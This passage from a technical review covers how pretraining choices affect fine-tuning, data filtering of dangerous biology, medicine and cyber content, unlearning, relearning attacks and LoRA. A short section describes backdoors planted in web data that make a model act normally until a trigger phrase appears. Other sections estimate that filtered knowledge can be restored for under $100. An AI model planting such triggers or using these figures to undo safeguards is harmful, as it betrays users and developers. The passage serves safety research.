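The remaining limits can matter in practice. When Llama and Qwen models copied about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin-like text, their mistakes almost always began at a token that was followed by a different token elsewhere in the passage. Veitsman and colleagues suggest letting a model use an ordinary copy-and-paste program for such text, which would avoid the errors without changing the model. The fine-tuning evidence comes from one small, old model, so larger models might overcome more of the limits, at least at the lengths people use.

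### When pretraining makes a model harder to change

The length of pretraining is also a design choice, and it can affect how well a model adapts afterwards. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, introduced the term "ossification" for cases where pretraining gets in the way of later learning. They pretrained models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code and compared them with models that had seen only Python. When there was little Python to learn from, pretraining helped enormously. For a model of 40 million weights with 300,000 characters of code, it was worth about 1,000 times that much extra code. In general, they found that pretraining was worth this much additional fine-tuning data:

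$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, $N$ is the number of weights, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the experiments. For English to Python, $\alpha$ was 0.18, so with ten times as much Python, pretraining was worth only about 1.5 times as many characters. The value of pretraining relative to the fine-tuning data therefore falls quickly as that data grows.

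With very large amounts of Python, pretraining began to hurt the smallest models. They never matched models trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times as much code as a model of that size could use well. Hernandez and colleagues compared the pretrained weights to a bad starting point that the model has trouble leaving. They also said that better training settings might remove the problem and that large models might not have it. Some of the affected models had only about a million weights, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

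*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) applied the same instruction tuning to snapshots of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving until pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens. After tuning, however, the final version was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version from 2.3 trillion tokens, and about 2% worse on a science benchmark. It performed about as well as a version pretrained on half as much text.

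To find the cause, the researchers pretrained models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. The improvement from further pretraining outweighed this extra damage at first, but not later. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect as noise.

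The researchers also proved that this happens in a much simpler model, made of two $d \times d$ matrices multiplied together. Such a model learns the patterns in its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If $\sigma_n$ is the strength of the $n$th pattern and $\gamma^2$ is the variance of the noise in each weight, then learning that pattern changes the error after noise by at least

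$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

Learning the pattern removes $\sigma_n^2$ of error, but the noise then distorts what the model learned, which adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$. The net effect is lower error for patterns stronger than $2d\gamma^2$, but once the remaining patterns are weaker than that, further pretraining makes the disturbed model worse.

Developers can reduce the damage by fine-tuning more gently, but then the model may learn less of the new task. When Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each of six tasks, long pretraining still eventually worsened general text prediction after fine-tuning on four of them, and performance on the task itself for two. The problem appeared in OLMo-1B at about 2,500 tokens per weight, but they did not see it in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. If that ratio is what matters, which nobody has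 established, the problem would appear in a 7-billion-weight model at about 17.5 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion, would be fairly close to the point where it appears.

### Learning rates as the possible culprit

Models may become fragile because of the learning rate rather than the amount of text. Developers usually lower the rate as pretraining goes on, so later snapshots have trained at lower rates as well as on more text. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that this decay causes the fragility.

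Their explanation depends on sharpness, which measures how steeply the error curves upwards when the weights move away from a good setting. If the curvature in some direction is $\lambda$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, one step of simple gradient descent multiplies the distance from the best point by $1 - \eta\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the best point and lands farther from it, so training can't settle in places sharper than $2/\eta$. In many networks, sharpness rises during training until it reaches this limit and then stays near it. Halving the learning rate doubles the limit, so the model can settle in a sharper place, where later changes to its weights do more damage.

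Two of the models Rofin and colleagues examined, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, were pretrained with a learning rate that stayed constant until near the end and then fell. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. This is hard to explain by the number of training tokens alone, because that number had been growing steadily.

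Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is a correlation and that most of their models had only 1 to 3 billion weights. The evidence also doesn't fully account for the earlier experiments. Springer and colleagues had noticed the same complication in OLMo-1B, so they lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and the models that trained for longer were still more fragile. But a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates, so training length and low learning rates could both contribute.

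If the learning rate is the cause, developers can address the problem during pretraining or afterwards. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares models whose learning rate falls to zero, falls to a tenth of its maximum or stays constant after its initial rise. The constant rate gave better models after fine-tuning, although lowering the rate normally gives a better base model. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) similarly supports limiting sharpness during pretraining, for instance by using a higher learning rate or a shorter decay. Developers with a finished model may not need to retrain it. If they kept a snapshot from just before the decay, they could start fine-tuning there. They could also fine-tune at a lower learning rate, which Rofin and colleagues found reduced forgetting even when models learned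 the new data equally well.

### Grammatical errors that appear early

A single training run can also show when a mistake takes hold. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small model on 100 million words and tested it repeatedly on 67 categories of English grammar. Each category has 1,000 pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and the model should assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

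In 34 categories, the model favoured the right sentences early in training and still did so at the end. In 9, it favoured the wrong sentences early and the right ones by the end. In the remaining 24, it favoured the wrong sentences both early and late. It did not go from right to wrong in any category. Much of the pattern was in place after about 6,000 of the 30,800 training steps.

Manna and colleagues suspect that common word pairs mislead the model. In "The boys who like Mary sing", the verb has to match "boys", but "Mary sings" is a more natural word pair than "Mary sing". A model that learns about neighbouring words first may prefer "sings" and keep that preference.

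Some of the 24 failures are probably due to faults in the test, because in several categories the supposedly bad sentences are acceptable on another reading or the good ones are very odd. The researchers also didn't try to correct the errors with further training. An error that lasts through one short run on very little text may well disappear in a model trained on thousands of times as much.

Some evidence suggests that skills missing from pretraining are hard to add later. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, describes earlier experiments with a model pretrained only on error-free solutions to mathematics problems. The model did not learn to correct its own mistakes from brief fine-tuning, whether with LoRA or by updating every weight. Full fine-tuning worked only when it lasted about as long as pretraining.

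### The optimizer leaves a trace

An optimizer is the algorithm that turns measured errors into changes to the weights. Most open-weight models were trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Some newer ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, were trained with variants of Muon, which updates each weight matrix as a whole, with about equal strength in every direction.

Two optimizers can fit the same data with different weights. Suppose a model must multiply the inputs 3 and 1 by two weights and get a total of 10. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) prove that a simplified Adam starting from zero keeps the largest weight as small as possible in problems like this, which here gives weights of 2.5 and 2.5. A simplified Muon makes the weights proportional to the inputs, giving 3 and 1. Both pairs give exactly 10, but an optimizer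 that takes over from the other starts from weights it would not have produced.

The researchers pretrained two models of 561 million weights, one with each optimizer, then fine-tuned each model separately with each optimizer. The table shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better), relative to the model before fine-tuning.

| Full fine-tuning with | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
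|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam | 0.739 | 0.710 |

Each model did best when fine-tuned with the same optimizer used to pretrain it. The difference was small, and it was even smaller with LoRA, which limits how far the weights can move. It was larger for Llama 2 7B, which Meta pretrained with Adam. After full fine-tuning on mathematics, that model answered 61.7% of test questions correctly with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. The Llama result is weaker evidence that switching optimizers caused the difference, because there was no Muon-pretrained version to compare it with, and Adam may simply suit that task better.

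The pretraining optimizer is probably the easiest of these choices to accommodate, because people who fine-tune a model can use the same one as long as its developer discloses it.

### What small models and short runs can miss

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and many stopped early. Allen-Zhu provides the clearest demonstration of why this matters, with 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion weights trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. In one set of comparisons, he added what he calls Canon layers to a Llama-style model. These replace the vector $h_t$ at each position with a mixture that includes the three positions before it:

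$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}$$

The $w$ vectors are learned, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The change adds at most 0.15% to the number of weights. In earlier tests of models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, its benefit was generally smaller than the variation between random starts. With at least ten times as much text, of better quality, the modified model did better in all eight matched comparisons. At 8 billion weights, it needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

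The OlmPool models were each trained on only 140 billion tokens, so a choice that had no consistent effect on them, such as storing some of the numbers in 8 bits during training, may still matter in a full-length run. The large differences that Bertsch and colleagues found are more likely to hold at that length, particularly the one they followed to 2 trillion tokens.

Even after a long training run, the wrong test can hide a difference between designs. Allen-Zhu also trained models that replace attention with a method that needs less computation because it compresses everything read so far into a fixed-size memory. These fixed-memory models often matched or beat ordinary models on standard benchmarks. He then gave both kinds of model five people's birth years, mixed into 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. At 8 billion weights, the ordinary models were right more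 than 97% of the time, and the best fixed-memory model was right 68% of the time. Nearly all the models failed a slightly harder question that required combining two statements, so that question couldn't show which design was better at the task.

The models that Bertsch and colleagues trained were also too weak for the HELMET tasks that require long answers, so they left those tasks out. They did not post-train the models, and they tested only models that use all their weights for every token, which many of the largest current models do not. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on how these four choices affect an agent that must keep track of many hours of work.

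## Experiments on training data: leaving it out beforehand and removing its effects afterwards

A model that lacks some knowledge can usually acquire it later by training on texts that contain it. Removing knowledge is harder, because its effects are spread over many weights. This suggests that developers who don't want a model to know something should keep it out of the pretraining data, though anyone who can train the model could still add it later.

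Researchers have pretrained matched models with and without certain data, then measured how much further training the models trained without it need to catch up. They have also tried to make finished models forget some of what they learned, then measured how easily that knowledge returns.

### Leaving out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on web text. For some of the models, they filtered out documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two suspicious keywords, about 8% of the pretraining data. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and put back those it classified as harmless. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The researchers trained every model on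 550 billion tokens, so they had to repeat a little of the text for the filtered ones.

The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about background knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a harder version, the model had to rate each answer separately and could not compare them. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

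O'Brien and colleagues tested how long the effects of filtering would last by training the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models pretrained on unfiltered data and then treated with circuit breaking, the best available method. Circuit breaking uses LoRA to scramble a model's internal processing of unwanted topics. Its effects also wore off quickly when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same articles had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology, because there was no suppressed knowledge to restore.

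The filtered models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, so filtering does not stop a model from using information it is given. Circuit breaking did prevent this, so the two methods complement each other, although no combination held up in every test. The researchers also tried replacing the missing documents with false ones written by another AI model. This worked no better than leaving the documents out, and often raised the filtered models' scores. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

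The experiment puts rough numbers on the asymmetry. By the rule from the second section ($C \approx 6ND$), pretraining one of these models took

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

and the further training took about $1.3 \times 10^{19}$, or 1,800 times less. At the prices and efficiency assumed there, that is $38,000 to $77,000 for pretraining without the data and $21 to $43 for the longest attempt to put it back.

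So the safeguard lasts much longer than the alternatives, but computing power is hardly an obstacle to removing it. O'Brien and colleagues accept this, but think good training data would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests, which are deliberately harmless, cost over $200,000 to make. Dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble, though nobody has measured how much the quality of the data matters.

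### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A model can learn from a few words in a document about something else. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases quoted in some of the English documents OpenAI trained it on. Removing every document that contains such a fragment would also remove a great deal of useful text.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to produce models with knowledge of biology but not of medicine. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. One version of the method kept these tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them. A stricter version replaced them with a placeholder.

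Token filtering did less damage to models' knowledge of biology than document filtering for the same loss of medical ability, and its effect grew with model size. Rathi and Radford found that an unfiltered model would need only 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as badly as the largest model trained with the stricter token filter, and about 1/30 to match the largest one trained with document filtering. The effect grew because unfiltered models improve faster at medicine than filtered ones as they get larger. On two medical exams, the largest filtered models did about as well as random guessing. One of these models wrongly described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

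The figure of 7,000 describes how slowly a model learns medicine from text with the medicine taken out. Undoing the filter by training on medical text takes far less training. Rathi and Radford compared how well filtering resists this with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a method that pushes a finished model's internal response to unwanted text towards a random vector. At 1.8 billion weights, the model with the strict token filter needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text as the RMU model to catch up. The model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model.

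Rathi and Radford tested whether a model that knows nothing about a subject is hard to control when the subject comes up. They trained their chat models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model with the strict token filter refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model with document filtering learned the rule badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think that refusing an unfamiliar subject is easy because the model only has to tell tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. Consistent with this, the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but probably not to refuse questions about neurology while answering questions about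 infections.

Filtering depends on the quality of the classifier, and Rathi and Radford found it very sensitive to wrong labels. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses some of the knowledge it should keep.

### Protein models that catch up for $80

Protein language models read a protein as a string of amino acids, learn to fill in missing ones, and can then help predict what a mutation will do. Developers usually release the weights, and as a precaution they have left viral data out of the training sets of some well-known models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this precaution in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, each trained on about 315 billion tokens.

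Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at viral proteins and had almost no effect on their performance on other proteins. Filtering hurt larger models more, as in Rathi and Radford's experiments. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for other proteins.

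Training the models on the withheld proteins restored the lost ability. For the largest model, this took at most $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, under half a percent of the computation used for pretraining, and cost less than $80. The retraining also made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. Most of the protein data is public, so the difficulty of obtaining data, which O'Brien and colleagues rely on, is largely absent.

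Larger protein models needed more training to catch up, both in total and as a share of their pretraining tokens. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as language models grew. The two results aren't quite comparable, because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each size and filter. They suggest that the training needed to catch up could become an obstacle for much larger models, but it is far from being one at 3 billion weights.

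Restoring what a filter removed takes little further training because the filtered model lacks some facts but has nearly everything else it needs to learn them. For example, it can already read scientific English or knows how proteins are generally put together. Hernandez and colleagues found with English and Python that pretraining can substitute for a great deal of extra data when a model moves to a new subject. Filtering leaves most of that advantage in place.

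### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

A developer could try to make the unwanted subject harder for the model to learn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the documents with the most medical content from the pretraining data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table gives the results for models with about a billion weights.

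| Method | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Catching up took 20 times as long after suppression as after document filtering, but only 3 times as long in the smallest model, so this advantage also grew with model size. General abilities declined little. But 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text. The advantage was also smaller on medical exam questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued training on medical papers, the suppressed models did no worse on these questions than the token-filtered models.

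Document filtering looks far weaker here than it did in *Deep Ignorance*, where it withstood hundreds of millions of tokens of fine-tuning. The models here are smaller, and the tests also measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning how they are usually written, without learning much medicine, but it has to know facts to answer the questions that O'Brien and colleagues used. Token counts from different experiments are therefore a poor guide to which filter is stronger.

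### Why filtering works better for facts than for manners

Developers have also filtered out toxic text, with less success. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained on cleaner text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour, even after safety training. They also tested some of these models and found that filtering did not reliably make them harder to corrupt by fine-tuning.

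They suggest that the difference lies in what the model has to learn. A specialised fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a filter can remove nearly every source of it, and a model that has never read about a particular mutation has little chance of guessing it. Rudeness requires no such knowledge, because a model can pick up the words of an insult from harmless text and learn what upsets people from novels and news reports. Willingness to help with a harmful request is even harder to filter out, because it differs little from willingness to help with anything else.

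Examples of bad behaviour may also help a model avoid it. Rathi and Radford point out that a model can recognise medical text by its unfamiliar words, but toxic text uses familiar words in a different way, so the model needs to have seen some to recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues present their distinction between knowledge and behaviour as a hypothesis. It fits the experiments so far, but nobody has tested it by filtering facts and attitudes out of the same model.

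Image generators provide a partial test, since a picture can be unsafe because of what it shows or what it means. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the same image model on collections with different shares of unsafe images, such as those showing violence or nudity. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were designed to produce an unsafe picture.

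| Unsafe images in the training data | Unsafe output | Increase over the cleanest model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 4.1 points |
| 5% | 25.5% | 8.9 points |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 9.8 points |

On the 1,000 harmless prompts, all the models produced unsafe pictures only about 1% of the time. Friedrich and colleagues describe the increase from 1.2% unsafe training images to 20.6% unsafe output as a 17-fold amplification. But most of this output appears even when the training data contains no unsafe images, so unsafe training images account for only about four percentage points of the 20.6%.

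The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images in the training data, 20.6% of the output was unsafe when the collection held 8 million images and 26.2% when it held 1 million. The model also saw each image more often in the smaller collection. To check whether this repetition explained the difference, the researchers trained another model for twice as long on a fixed mix, and its unsafe output barely changed.

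With stricter filtering, which kept only images that four separate classifiers all judged safe, the model still produced unsafe pictures 13.6% of the time. It had probably learned to combine harmless elements into harmful scenes. Filtering had the most effect on nudity and sexual content, where a model has to know what something looks like. Hateful pictures and pictures of self-harm showed no clear relation to the share of unsafe training images. This is roughly what we would expect from the distinction between knowledge and behaviour.

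Fine-tuning then undid much of the benefit. The researchers trained every model further on a small collection of attractive pictures, all of which the four classifiers judged safe. Unsafe output rose in every model. It rose most in the cleanest, from 16.6% to 25.3%, which is almost as high as in the most contaminated model before fine-tuning. Friedrich and colleagues think the extra training made the pictures more realistic, which made unsafe ones easier to recognise as unsafe. If they are right, the fine-tuning improved a general skill that the model could also use for harmful pictures, rather than teaching it anything harmful.

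### Biases and planted data

The cleanest image model remained the safest after fine-tuning, although its lead over the most contaminated one shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points. The difference in pretraining data still affected the models' behaviour after fine-tuning on data that did not directly address it. By contrast, Veitsman and colleagues trained a model on the task where pretraining had given it a preference for looking forwards in a text, and that preference largely disappeared. A bias may well be easy to remove when developers know about it and can write examples against it, and may otherwise persist. But two experiments on such different models are weak evidence for a general rule, and neither involved the social stereotypes that people usually mean by bias.

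Planted data is a harder case because the attacker wants it to go unnoticed. An attacker might publish pages that teach a model to behave normally until it sees a certain phrase, and then to recommend a particular product or write faulty code. This hidden rule is called a backdoor. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of research up to mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) rate backdoors as the kind of unwanted content that is hardest to remove after training.

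We would expect this because training changes a behaviour when it shows up and affects the measured error. Ordinary post-training examples almost never contain the attacker's phrase, so they do little to change the backdoor. Developers could train against it if they knew the phrase, but the attacker has no reason to tell them. The survey's ranking is a judgement about the methods it covers, not the result of an experiment comparing backdoors with other kinds of data, so it doesn't show how many backdoors survive in practice.

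### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot filtered material about cyberattacks out of the training data while developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models, which it introduced in October 2026. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtered model thus failed twice as often (19% of the time instead of 9.5%), but it still outscored its predecessor.

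Moonshot may not have filtered all of its pretraining data. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed the material from mid-training, the late stage with more carefully chosen data, and from its reinforcement learning tasks. If so, the model could still have learned a good deal about security from earlier web text.

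Hacking is also less suited to filtering than virology. Someone who understands a program well enough to repair it can often see how to break it. Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general coding skills, and a model with those skills can work out much of what the filter removed. The comparison covers only the model as Moonshot released it, so it doesn't show how much of the gap further training would close. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by November 4, which would let anyone with enough processors test this.

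### Exact unlearning

If a developer has already trained a model on private information, a copyrighted book or dangerous knowledge, it is too late to filter the data, but the developer can try to remove its effects through unlearning. Researchers first developed unlearning largely because of privacy law, which can give people a right to have their data erased.

The strictest standard is exact unlearning. The result must be indistinguishable from a model that never saw the data. If $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ is all the training data, $F$ is the part to forget and $U$ is the unlearning procedure, then exact unlearning requires

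$$U(A(D), F) \sim A(D \setminus F)$$

Here $D \setminus F$ is the data without $F$. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different weights. The symbol $\sim$ therefore means that both sides produce each possible model with the same probability. Retraining on $D \setminus F$ meets this standard by definition, but it takes the full compute of pretraining.

A method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) can remove a record's effects without retraining everything from scratch. As Lizzo and Heck (2026) explain in *Unlearning in LLMs*, the developer divides the data into separate parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each. The models' outputs are then combined into one answer, for example by voting. Suppose there are 20 shards, each cut into 10 slices. The developer adds the slices to a model's training one at a time and saves the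 model after each. If somebody's record is in the seventh slice of one shard, the developer resumes training from the copy saved after the sixth slice, leaving the record out. The other 19 models don't need to change because they weren't trained on that record.

This has worked well for classifying images and for data in tables. Lizzo and Heck consider it rarely practical for large language models because it needs a special training process and much more storage. The developer also has to choose it before training, so it can't be used on an existing model. Dividing the text is another problem, because each of the 20 models would learn from only a twentieth of it, and language models owe much of their ability to learning from all of it at once. Answering a question would also mean running 20 models.

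SISA also relies on the unwanted data being in one place. A single person's record may be, but text about a subject such as virology is spread over millions of web pages and would turn up in every shard. The developer would then have to retrain all the models, which is what SISA was meant to avoid.

### How approximate methods change the weights

Approximate unlearning gives up the guarantee and aims for a model that behaves as if it had forgotten. Developers usually start with examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $L_F$ for the model's error on the text to be forgotten, each step is

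$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla L_F(\theta)$$

Changing the minus sign in the normal training update to a plus makes the error on the unwanted text rise instead of fall. This moves the weights in a new direction, not back along the path they took in pretraining. Since the error can rise without limit, the model may soon lose other abilities. Developers can limit the damage by also training on text they want to keep. They can also use a gentler objective, such as negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the unwanted text as a bad answer that the model should avoid.

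Other methods work on the model's internal activity, as RMU does, or directly on the weights. For example, a developer can fine-tune a copy of the model on the unwanted material, calculate how its weights changed, and subtract that change from the original:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - (\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta)$$

If fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, subtracting that increase from the original weight would give 0.47. This works to the extent that learning more about a subject and forgetting it change the weights in opposite directions, which is only roughly true.

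Some methods run a small extra model alongside the original to make unwanted answers less likely, without changing the original's weights. A company can do this on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the extra model.

### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

After unlearning, a model may answer questions about a subject no better than chance, either because it has lost the knowledge or because it still has it but no longer expresses it. Relearning tests distinguish the two cases. Researchers make the model forget a set of unrelated facts, such as the years in which various events took place, then teach it some of them again and ask about the rest. The model can't work out the year of one event from the year of another, so if it remembers the dates it wasn't retaught, they must still have been in its weights.

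This happens with most methods. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, cite earlier tests in which more than 88% of the knowledge that leading methods had supposedly removed came back.

Looking inside the model helps explain why. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used unlearning methods on facts about celebrities in two models, each with about 3 billion weights. To measure how each internal value affected the probability of the correct answer, they multiplied the value by the rate at which the probability changed with it. Values with a positive result supported the answer, and those with a negative result opposed it. After unlearning, most of the support remained, though erasing the facts should have removed it. The common methods added new opposition that cancelled out the support, and later training can easily upset this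 balance.

When Yang and colleagues retaught one of these models, Llama 3.2, a tenth of the facts, it got up to 68% of the other questions right, depending on the unlearning method. After training on 1,000 harmless instruction-following examples, it recovered between 14% and 33% of the answers. The smaller figures are weak evidence, because random guessing would get about a third of the questions right. But Qwen 2.5, which had been made to unlearn the facts with gradient ascent, recovered 64% after the same harmless training, which is hard to explain by luck.

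To prevent this, Yang and colleagues penalised any growth in opposition during unlearning, so that the model had to reduce the support instead. In Llama, relearning a tenth of the facts then brought back only 15% of the others, compared with 48% for the method they had started from. NPO, which lacks this penalty, came close at 18%. In Qwen, the penalised method let 5% of the others return after a tenth of the facts were relearned, but 29% after three tenths.

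Xiao and colleagues explain the problem differently. A model's internal activity varies much more along some directions than along others. They found that unlearning mostly changes the directions with the most variation, and that relearning repairs the same directions fastest. In a simplified model, the share of a change that relearning reverses is

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the amount of variation along the direction, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose that relearning reverses 95% of the change along a strong direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variation, the same number of steps reverses only 3%. Xiao and colleagues therefore designed a method, minor component unlearning (MCU), that ignores the strong directions and works on the weak ones.

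They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, where random guessing scores 25%. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which makes the feed-forward layers' outputs differ from the originals. CIR is an earlier technique that removes the strong directions from weight updates.

| Method | Score after unlearning | Score after relearning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
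| None (original model) | 57.6 | | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

The last combination clearly improves on RMU, which lost almost all its effect and did more damage to general knowledge. Much of the improvement comes from CIR, however. Adding MCU to plain RMU changed very little, and adding it to MLP Breaking with CIR lowered the final score by another 5.6 points. These results also cover only a limited amount of relearning. The formula implies that a hundred times as many steps would bring back the weak directions too, although Xiao and colleagues argue that the training signal along them would largely cancel out.

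Shankar and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they reviewed produces the equivalent of a model retrained without the data. They distinguish between models that no longer express the knowledge, models in which its internal traces are weaker, and models that no longer contain it. The weakest result, suppression, may be enough if a company wants its chatbot to stop reciting a copyrighted novel and keeps the weights to itself, because users can't retrain the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further, and even harmless fine-tuning may bring the text back.

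## The mathematics of LoRA: what a low-rank update can and cannot change

Full fine-tuning of a large model takes far more memory than running it, because the optimizer keeps extra numbers for every weight it may change. Many people therefore use LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues developed at Microsoft (*LoRA*, 2021). On GPT-3, it cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The saving comes from a restriction on how each weight matrix may change, and that restriction also determines which early design choices LoRA can alter.

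### The update, step by step

Take a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, which turns an input vector $x$ into $W_0x$. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices beside it, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The output becomes

$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a constant that the developer chooses. $A$ condenses the input into $r$ numbers, and $B$ spreads those numbers over the $d$ outputs.

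Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The product $BA$ is then zero, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. Starting both matrices at zero would not work. If $G$ contains the rates at which the error $L$ changes with each entry of the full matrix, the corresponding rates for the two thin matrices are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,GA^{\top} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top}G$$

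When $B$ is zero, the second rate is zero, so the first step changes only $B$. $A$ starts to change once $B$ is nonzero. If $A$ were also zero at the start, neither matrix would ever change.

Dividing by $r$ keeps early training the same at every rank. $BA$ is a sum of $r$ products, each made from one column of $B$ and one row of $A$, and the first step changes each product by the same amount on average. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, mentions learning curves so similar at different ranks that the researchers suspected a bug.

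After training, the developer can add the update to the original matrix and store the sum, $W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. The merged matrix is the same size as the original, so the model runs at the same speed. Subtracting the update restores the original, apart from rounding errors. The developer can also store updates separately and switch between them. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take 354 gigabytes this way, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies.

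For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 at rank 16, LoRA trains

$$16 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 131{,}072$$

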